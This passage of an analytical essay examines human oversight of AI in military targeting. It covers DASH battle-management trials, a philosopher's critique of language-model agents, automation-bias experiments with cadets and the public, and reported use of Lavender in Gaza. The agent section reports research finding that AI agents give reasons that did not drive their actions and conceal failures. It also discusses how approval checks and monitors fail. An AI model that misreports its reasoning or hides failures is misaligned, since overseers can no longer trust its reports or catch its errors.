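Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in a follow-up interview, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately given people trained mostly in air operations unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled and drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put participants under heavy time pressure and had them work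 with unclassified approximations of the networks and performance data they normally use.

Both sides received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the company behind the 97% result had done a lot of work beforehand to standardise the data, adjust the spreadsheets and translate the written guidance into a form its software could use. A human planner with a well-organised summary might have scored higher too.

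The comparison is also between the best of several tools and ordinary human performance. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives scores for the other tools. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. He also said generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% score may therefore be weak evidence about the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH-2, in which a weapon could not see through cloud.

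The result still has some value because staff in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that retains every line of the briefing would help them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

The 48% figure is more troubling for supervision, because planners presumably thought their own plans would work and were wrong about half the time. Recognising a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one, but someone who doesn't know what a jammer can do will struggle with both. Henley reports that participants' trust in the software rose during the trial, but not how often they caught a faulty plan. Bainbridge's problem applies here too, since people are judging a machine that the Air Force wants because it plans better than they do.

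### Six-tenths of a second per plan

At 6,000 plans an hour, a single reviewer who looked at every plan would have

3,600 seconds ÷ 6,000 plans = 0.6 seconds per plan.

At 20 problems an hour, a reviewer has three minutes to choose among 300 candidate plans for each problem. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each plan would get through six of the 300. At that pace, reading all 6,000 plans from one hour would take one reviewer 50 hours, or 50 reviewers one hour.

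A sensible commander would not try to check every plan. Ohlund told Henley that software can explore many courses of action although people carry out only some of them, and he told DefenseScoop that the DASH-2 tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A reviewer who reads only the top three plans for each problem has 60 to read in an hour, or one a minute, which is hard but possible.

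The reviewer can also be strict, because rejecting a good plan does little harm when there are hundreds of others. Suppose 3% of the plans are faulty and the reviewer judges both good and faulty plans correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 plans, the reviewer approves on average about 78 good ones and 0.6 faulty ones. Fewer than 1% of the approved plans are faulty, so even a mediocre reviewer removes most of the risk, provided the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

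### What a ranking assumes

Checking only the top few plans works if the ranking reliably puts good plans there. The published validity figures don't separate top-ranked plans from the rest, so they can't show whether the ranking did so.

The main difficulty is that the same software writes and ranks the plans. If it doesn't take into account that cloud blocks infrared sensors, it can't mark a plan down for ignoring cloud. It may even rank such a plan higher, because an attack looks more likely to succeed when the weather is ignored. The more plans the software compares, the more chances there are for a flawed one to rank first.

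For the same reason, several top plans can share one flaw. Suppose 10% of plans are faulty and the ranking doesn't affect how likely a top plan is to be faulty. If the faults were independent, the top three plans would all be faulty in 1 of 1,000 problems. If every fault came from an omission that made all the plans for a problem faulty, this would happen in 1 of 10. A commander may feel reassured that three plans agree when they all contain the same mistake.

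The ranking must also reflect what the commander wants, including preferences that are hard to score, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too much on quantitative measures when software generates courses of action. His example is the American "body count" in Vietnam, which was easy to tally but a bad guide to who was winning.

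Some of these problems have simple remedies. Before a person sees the plans, a separate program could reject any that violate a known limit, such as a plan to use an infrared weapon through cloud. A second tool that uses different data could rank the plans again. A reviewer could also look at a few random plans from further down the list to see which plans the ranking excludes. These measures catch errors that someone has thought of or that show up as disagreements, but neither a rule nor a second tool helps much with a factor that everyone overlooked.

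### More steps, and more tasks

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in one workflow. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, the first identified things on the battlefield, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and the third generated courses of action.

Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each of three tools were independently right 97% of the time, about 91% of the results would be free of error. With 13 equally accurate steps, the figure would fall to about 67%. Later steps may catch earlier mistakes, so the true figure could be higher. But ranking the plans at the end can't correct a wrong identification at the start. If the first tool labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, the reviewer may be choosing among 300 plans that all attack it.

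Automation could instead give people more time to check. If the software does a job in eight seconds that used to take 16 minutes, the staff have almost 16 minutes left to examine the result. But the team of Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager at the May experiment, used much of the time it saved to take on more work. He said that one tasking had taken them 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time. That still leaves roughly ten minutes for each, far more than 0.6 seconds.

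It is unclear whether the work also became mentally easier. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data at DASH-2, but Henley gives no figures. After another trial in July 2026, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* reports this claim, again without numbers. It also reports that the Air Force intends to move validated tools onto the classified networks that crews would use in war. Before that happens, it would be worth putting a few deliberately faulty plans at the top of the list and counting how many the battle managers reject.

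### The argument against language-model agents

In DASH-2, the software answered a question set by a person's tasking order. Software with more freedom would be harder to supervise. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that in some roles it would make human judgment ineffectual. She is writing about agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such an agent interprets a goal, plans steps towards it, uses tools such as databases or sensors, checks the results, and repeats the cycle until it judges the goal achieved. She objects to using these agents for battle management and for "data fusion", which means combining reports from many sources into one picture.

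Governments and scholars disagree about what human control of weapons should involve, but in her view it must at least mean that a human judgment helps explain why the force struck one target and not another. She argues that the commander's intention and the evidence about the target mostly explain a strike. If an agent interprets the intention and selects the evidence, the officer who approves the strike contributes little to the explanation.

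Davidovic compares that officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the police officer's omission is the main reason the suspect is wrongly charged.

Her examples are hypothetical. She builds several of them around Lattice, a command system from the American company Anduril, though she acknowledges there is no public evidence that it runs on a language-model agent. It is also unclear how far her argument applies to DASH. In Warrior Maven's *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, Ohlund mentions "agentic workflows, large language models" when discussing the 2025 trials, but the Air Force hasn't named the companies. The Pentagon called for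 agents in battle management in its 2026 AI strategy, so her argument is worth considering before they are deployed.

### Testing the four features

Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful and, she argues, take decisions away from people: initiative, interpretation, goal-orientedness and dynamic memory.

*Initiative* means that the agent decides when to gather more evidence and when to ask a person. In one of her examples, an agent remembers that tree shade made an enemy vehicle look a different colour, so the next time it accepts lower confidence without consulting anyone. She adds that even if programmers write rules for when the agent must ask, the language model will still interpret them.

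That last step goes too far, because ordinary software can block an action until a person approves it, however the language model interprets the rule. Similarly, a Patriot launcher on standby would not fire even when its battery was in automatic mode. Davidovic herself recommends including parts of the system that no language model interprets. Such blocks are less effective against omissions, because an agent that stops looking for evidence too early may never reach the point where it has to ask for approval. Adding more approval points can also lead to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests from an agent stop paying attention to what they approve.

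*Interpretation* is the most serious of the four for a supervisor. Davidovic imagines a drone that shows four vehicles, a patrol that reports a "small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request that suggests a different number. An agent could interpret the disagreement and present one coherent picture. If the agent is wrong, the officer may never learn that the sources disagreed.

People already depend on such summaries, though. The officers on the Vincennes relied on a label that a shipmate had entered, and according to Davidovic, an older fusion system would probably just display the reading with the highest confidence. An officer can question a human analyst, but asking an agent to explain itself is less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues report that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions and can conceal failures. The display could keep the conflicting reports visible next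 to the agent's conclusion, but an officer would have time to read them only for a handful of targets, not for thousands.

The company with the best result in DASH-3 had done much of the interpreting before the trial began, by turning the written guidance into usable data. People could in principle have checked that data without time pressure. The 97% score is therefore weak evidence about how well software would handle raw, contradictory reports.

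*Goal-orientedness* means that the agent breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as events change. An agent told to keep control of the air over a sector might create goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, then put interception first when a new aircraft appears. Davidovic worries that these smaller goals won't reflect the commander's intention. Human subordinates also turn broad orders into smaller tasks, so delegation alone can't be the problem. A commander could approve the agent's list of goals before it starts and require it to stop if the list changes. This is slower, and it works only if the agent's actions match the list. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced software developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions.

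With *dynamic memory*, the agent uses past observations and decisions to interpret new ones. It might raise its estimate of a threat because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. Two situations that look identical to the officer can therefore produce different recommendations, and the officer can't easily tell whether the difference reflects relevant experience or a mistake. Memory also makes test results less reliable, because an agent that passed last month may behave differently after new experience. Of the four features, this one seems the easiest to limit. Engineers can record which memories the agent used, freeze its memory during a mission, or restore an earlier version to repeat a decision. But freezing the memory loses some of its benefit, and a record helps more with a later investigation than with a decision due in three minutes.

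### How much the argument proves

Davidovic argues that people couldn't monitor the agents as they work because nobody could follow so much processing in real time. The monitoring would need another AI system, and the human would then be judging whether the monitor works rather than whether the target is right. The DASH-2 numbers support her point about volume. But a supervisor can prevent some of the harm without following all the processing. For example, an officer can check a proposed target against an independent source and reject it if the source shows a school, without understanding how the agent chose it.

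Her standard therefore differs from the one that matters most for catching errors. She asks whether human judgment explains the outcome, which is important for deciding who is responsible. A safety check can be valuable even if it explains little about the strikes that go ahead, as long as it stops enough of the bad ones. The prosecutor comparison supports this, since a prosecutor who could search the police files might have found the video. The reviewer in that story lacks independent access to the evidence and the time to use it.

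Her conclusion holds where the agent controls all the evidence or the tempo leaves no time to look elsewhere. In those cases, a person's final approval adds almost nothing. She considers banning language-model agents from data fusion and battle management but thinks a ban is unrealistic. Instead, she wants forces to stop treating human approval as a central safeguard where it can't work, to test these systems in new ways, including together with their operators, and to limit how far human judgment can be from the outcome. The last is the hardest to turn into a rule, and she doesn't specify where the limit should be.

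## Experiments on how soldiers treat machine advice

Human approval is a useful check only if the person accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. Researchers have studied this by giving soldiers, officer cadets and civilians advice described as coming from a machine or a human analyst, and recording whether they followed it. The results don't support the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But most of the experiments measured how often people took the advice, not how often they were right to take it, so they give only limited evidence that soldiers catch a machine's mistakes.

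### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered advice, and participants could change their answer.

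Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right or wrong. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured participants' background in AI with an index based on what they had heard about AI, which applications they had used, and what they knew about the technology. They estimated that people with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their account, novices distrust AI, people with some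 knowledge trust it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

The evidence that the switching rate rises is stronger than the evidence that it falls. The published formula gives a rate of 16% only at an index score of 1. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as the figure for novices. If novices and the highest scorers change their answers equally often, the rate alone can't show that one group is averse to AI and the other well calibrated. The rate includes switches to both right and wrong advice, so it measures how much people relied on the AI, not whether they should have.

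### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they distinguished right advice from wrong.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
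| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

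The paper reports two sets of switching rates without explaining why they differ. Including the rounds without advice can't explain the gap, because that would lower the cadets' 14% only to about 12%. In both groups the lower rate is about half the higher one, and about half the advice was wrong, so the rates in the text may include only some of the switches, such as those towards wrong advice. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public.

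Kahn and her co-authors measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds, and the public did so in 143 of 1,592. But these totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this error. The adjusted estimates are more useful because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. They suggest that wrong advice led cadets to give up a correct answer about one time in 12, and the public nearly one time in five.

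The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but their count of rejections seems to include people whose first answer was already correct. The advice would have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If they did as well as they had during practice, about 199 of their first answers were already correct. That leaves only about 30 rounds in which they rejected correct advice, not far from the 20 in which they switched to wrong advice.

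The experiment also tested only errors of commission, not errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer first and never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention. Errors of omission may be the harder of the two to catch in an air defence crew or a planning staff.

### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it. The cadets did score higher than the public on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25). More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

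But the cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, particularly from an adviser with "extensive testing and training". Some of the public's apparent automation bias may therefore have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

The difference in skill also works in the opposite direction. Only a person who starts with the right answer can switch to the wrong one, so the cadets probably had more chances to make this error. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

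Their adjustment also weakens the explanation based on knowledge of AI. Background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, and cadets still differed from the public after accounting for it. They tested for a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn described. The analysis also does not show whether the cadets benefited from their education, the academy's selection of students, or something else.

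The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying an aircraft doesn't require knowledge of technology. That is a good argument about people's ability to do the task, but their willingness to take a computer's advice may have changed. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets were all at one American academy, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

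A comparison within the cadet group avoids most of these problems. Using the lower set of rates, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets relied on a description of the testing that they couldn't check, which suggests that an army that overstates how well it has tested a system could mislead even careful officers.

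### Israeli personnel and the decision to strike

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested decisions about whether to kill someone in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Such decisions involve much more responsibility than identifying a drawing of an aircraft. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system, including its interface. The project's outline, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the basic comparison, in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts.

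In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI system. The gap was especially clear when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky doesn't give its size, and he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. He argues that legal and ethical scholars have repeatedly assumed, without testing it, that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations.

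The assumption that soldiers defer to AI because it seems more objective than people needed testing, and these results count against a simple version of it. If soldiers did defer for that reason, they should have approved more strikes on the AI's advice, but they approved fewer.

However, a comparison between AI and human advice can't rule out automation bias, because people can trust human analysts too much as well. Suppose that only 60 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and that participants approve 80 when the advice comes from a human and 70 when it comes from AI. They are more sceptical of the AI, but on its advice they still approve at least ten strikes that they should reject.

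Closing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement. In the same example, if fuller information raises approvals of AI-recommended strikes from 70 to 80, the gap disappears, but participants now approve at least 20 strikes they should reject. The gap could also close because participants become more sceptical of the human analysts. Fuller information improves judgment only if it helps participants approve more of the sound strikes or fewer of the unsound ones.

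Besides a rise in approvals, Shandler and his co-authors claim that "explainable AI" features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations, according to their abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints. People who think harder may well judge better, but testing this requires including recommendations with flaws that a careful reader could detect. If explanations help, participants should reject more of the flawed recommendations and approve more of the sound ones.

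It may also be unwise for an army to remove all of this reluctance. When many civilians are at risk, a reviewer who demands more evidence from a machine may prevent a disaster. The same reviewer may also reject a sound recommendation and leave an enemy free to attack. An approval rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied decisions about whether to shoot. They tested "vision AI", software that draws boxes around objects in a video and labels them. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. They played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon with a mouse and had to protect colleagues on a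 reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels that imitated those of a real product, Athena AI. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of war.

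The labels had no statistically significant effect, either in helping the trainees when correct or in misleading them when wrong. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it, and these trainees may not have.

Labels could have helped the trainees in the first set, where they were much more likely to decide correctly when the stranger had a rifle than when he had a camera. If the published estimates for the clearer footage are read as a standard logit model, they imply correct decisions about 93% of the time with a rifle and only about 29% with a camera, meaning the trainees would have shot most of the people carrying cameras. In the second set, the trainees were nearly always right, so the labels could do little to improve their decisions.

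With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Even in the best-measured case, correct labels could have raised or lowered a 50% chance of a correct decision by about ten percentage points without the change being statistically significant.

The researchers had also told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. A real army should give soldiers the same honest warning, but a general warning doesn't help them tell a correct label from a wrong one. It would be more useful to tell them which objects the software tends to confuse, and in what conditions.

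Dobos and colleagues' other explanation is that people prefer what they can see for themselves. This fits Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, in which participants changed their answers somewhat more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and could see less of the aircraft. The Australian result may therefore apply to a gunner with a clear video feed but not to an officer reviewing a list of targets. An officer who can see only the evidence that the software has selected has no independent view to prefer.

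### Training, explanations and independent checks

The usual proposal is better training. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025), for example, recommends guidance and training that help people assess a system's output critically. The West Point result is encouraging, but cadets were not randomly assigned to training. Better evidence comes from the 40 aircrew who practised validating targets for 45 minutes and then made fewer errors than a control group. They practised the checking itself rather than taking a general course on AI.

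A short course on AI might even make people rely on it more. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with some background in AI took its advice more often than people with none. The survey didn't follow the same people through a course, so it can't show that training caused the difference. Still, it suggests that trainers should measure how often students catch errors, since students could become more confident without judging any better.

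Explanations have mixed effects. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias and explainable AI by Romeo and Conti, who report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

An explanation such as "High confidence: vehicle matches known launcher" gives a reviewer a reason to approve but nothing to check. Showing the original image, its date, and a conflicting report gives the reviewer a chance to find a mistake, though the system may still have left out the decisive evidence.

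A stronger measure is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. A reviewer who has already identified a building as a clinic should be less likely to overlook it when the machine labels the building a command post. Participants in the aircraft experiment always answered before receiving advice, which may have made all of them less susceptible to bad advice. If the recommendation had come first, as it does in many decision-support systems, cadets might have followed wrong advice more than one time in 12.

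If a reviewer has to repeat the whole analysis, the army loses much of the speed it bought the software for. It could require a full independent judgment only for strikes that endanger many civilians and for a random sample of the rest. The sample would help it check whether the supposedly easy cases really are easy.

The legal article *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues for verification at every stage, including some precautions outside the operator's role. For instance, a separate team could test the system's data before an operation, when nobody is waiting for permission to fire.

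### Why a better machine can make people less careful

Improving the machine, seemingly the simplest remedy, can make people check it less. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who check a reliable system rarely find errors, so they have less and less reason to keep checking.

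Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The review makes a slightly different comparison, between consistently high accuracy and accuracy that varies. Variation may keep people alert by reminding them that the system can fail. This doesn't mean that armies should prefer unreliable software, or that every improvement in accuracy makes people less careful.

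More automation bias also doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to miss. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% of them wrong, and its supervisor misses a fifth of the errors, so 20 get through. If a better version is wrong only 1% of the time, at most 10 errors can get through, even if the supervisor stops checking altogether. But if the better version is wrong 3% of the time and the supervisor misses 80% of its errors, 24 get through, which is more than before the improvement.

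The danger is greater if conditions change. A supervisor who has come to trust a system after months of accurate recommendations may keep trusting it when the enemy changes tactics or the sensors begin to fail. In the example, if the 1% system's error rate returned to 10% and the supervisor had stopped checking, 100 errors would get through instead of 20.

### Fatigue, repetition and pressure to produce targets

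None of these surveys and simulations reproduces months of routine work with a mostly reliable machine. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each Australian trainee watched about four minutes of video. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any army should tolerate from a fielded system. Participants had little chance to get tired or to form the habit of approving recommendations that were nearly always right.

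The low rate of automation bias among cadets may not last through a long deployment. The cadets completed only ten rounds and got no feedback on the results. If trust grows through repeated success, the experiment can't show how much they would trust the same system after a thousand good recommendations. Fatigue might also weaken a reviewer's judgment, though it could make some people reject unfamiliar advice because they lack the energy to examine it.

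The experiments also did not include a commander demanding results. An intelligence source quoted in The Conversation said of the war in Gaza, "We were constantly being pressured: bring us more targets." CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less opportunity to deliberate when their organisation treats the speed and scale of targeting as success. Such pressure could explain why someone who is sceptical of AI in a survey might still approve its recommendations quickly at work. It might also explain why Israeli officers reportedly spent only seconds checking targets from the AI system Lavender, though Fortune (2024) could not verify those reports and Kahn and colleagues think they were probably wrong.

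Kahn and colleagues also distinguish a person's bias from an organisation's instructions. If standard procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, an officer who judges that accuracy correctly may still approve a bad recommendation by following them. Testing individual officers would not reveal this problem. Kahn and colleagues propose team experiments, which could include a superior who sets deadlines and asks why the list of approved targets is so short.

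## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Two recent wars provide evidence from real operations, though most of it comes from anonymous officers and officials. In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used a program called Lavender to help identify suspected militants. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff turn it into targets. Both are decision-support systems, which leave the decision to strike to a person, but how much that person really decided is disputed.

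### How a Lavender score became a strike

The fullest account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army gave the Lavender program data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the program learned their shared characteristics. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and the list of potential targets peaked at 37,000 names.

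After an officer checked a name, a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted a targeting officer when the person entered his family home. Staff then chose a bomb and considered how many civilians the strike might kill, and the air force bombed the house. People could intervene at at least seven points.

| Stage | What people could decide | What the officers said happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Who counts as a Hamas operative | The data included some civil defence workers |
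| Threshold | What score makes someone a target | Officers lowered it on days with too few targets |
| Identity check | Whether this person is a militant | For junior suspects, officers checked only that the target was male |
| Tracking | Whose home to watch | One officer added about 1,200 names on his own initiative |
| Weapon | Guided or unguided bomb | Junior suspects got unguided bombs, to save the expensive ones |
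| Civilian harm | How many civilians a strike may kill | In the first weeks, the limit was 15 or 20 for each junior suspect |
| Last look | Whether the target is at home | Sometimes nobody verified this, and the bomb hit a house without the target |

Whoever chose the training data or the threshold for an attack affected thousands of people at once, while an officer checking a name could correct one mistake. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of an Israeli military AI centre said that his staff ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and set that threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. People did set the threshold, but without looking at the individuals it would turn into targets.

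### The 20-second check

A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He only had to confirm that the target was a man, for example from his voice. The armed wings have no female members, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said officers had checked more thoroughly at first but stopped when Lavender kept turning out to be right.

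The IDF rejects this account. In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

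Part of this denial is compatible with the officers' account, because people can skip a check that a directive requires. The claim that no system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

A later Washington Post investigation by Dwoskin (2024), *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, reprinted in the NZ Herald, complicates both versions. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people and found that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system that proposes targets such as tunnels and rocket launchers. Two people told her that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but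 cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

Kahn and colleagues cite Dwoskin's investigation to argue that the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, but the investigation doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Although it shows that many checks took much longer than 20 seconds, Dwoskin also repeats the claim that some of them established only the target's sex.

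The depth of the check probably varied with the unit, the week and the target's importance. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended the quick approvals by saying that only senior commanders were worth an analyst's time. The officers also disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects ended after a week or two, while others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war.

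### Was there time for a better check?

Checking the whole list at B.'s pace would have taken

37,000 names × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours.

One person could do that in 26 eight-hour shifts, but Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. The table shows how long various checks would have taken if all 300 had shared the work equally.

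| Time per name | Total work | Work per person |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 123 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

These figures are optimistic, because the soldiers had other work and not all of them vetted targets. But the length of the list alone doesn't explain a 20-second check. The group could have spent three minutes on every name in less than a day, or an hour on each in about ten 12-hour shifts. B.'s own workload doesn't seem to explain it either, since 50 names a day at 20 seconds each take only 17 minutes. The army seems to have decided that checking junior suspects more thoroughly wasn't worth the effort or the delay.

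*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes time shortages inherent in a situation from those that commanders induce. A Patriot crew facing a missile is inherently short of time. In Gaza, according to press reports, commanders induced the shortage by expecting people to keep up with the software. A suspect may be at home for only a few hours, so the last steps before a strike can be urgent, but analysts could have established who he was days earlier.

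### What a 10% error rate implies

The officers said that the army knew about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not members of the Hamas military wing. The figure came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names, after which the army authorised sweeping use of the system. Applied to the whole list, it gives

37,000 × 10% = 3,700 people wrongly marked.

If the sample had 300 names, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, for a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. This range estimates how many people were wrongly listed, not how many were killed by mistake, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list.

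The error rate also probably changed with the threshold. Lowering it adds people whom the program rates as less likely to be militants, so a larger share of them will be civilians. B. recalled that with a broader definition of an operative, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. A sample drawn at one threshold can't measure the list's accuracy at another.

Checking that the target was male would have caught few of these errors. According to B., most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who would pass the check. If a fifth of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would remove those 740 but miss the other 2,960, or 80% of the errors, even if the supervisor never misheard a voice.

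Even a perfect check of targets' identities would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths, if the reported limits on civilian harm are accurate. Suppose the army bombs 100 homes, each strike kills the target and five other civilians, and ten of the targets are civilians misidentified as militants. These strikes kill 510 civilians. A perfect check would prevent ten strikes and 60 of those deaths, about 12%. The other 450 civilians would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants, because the rules allowed that many civilian deaths per strike.

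The IDF denies that it applied blanket limits. It told The Guardian that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each target individually and doesn't strike when the harm would be excessive. A soldier described one such assessment to Dwoskin, for a campaign against about 50 buildings. Software estimated how many people remained in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the usual population. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. Human Rights Watch (2024) also concluded that four of the Israeli military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

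### Maven and the work of 2,000 people

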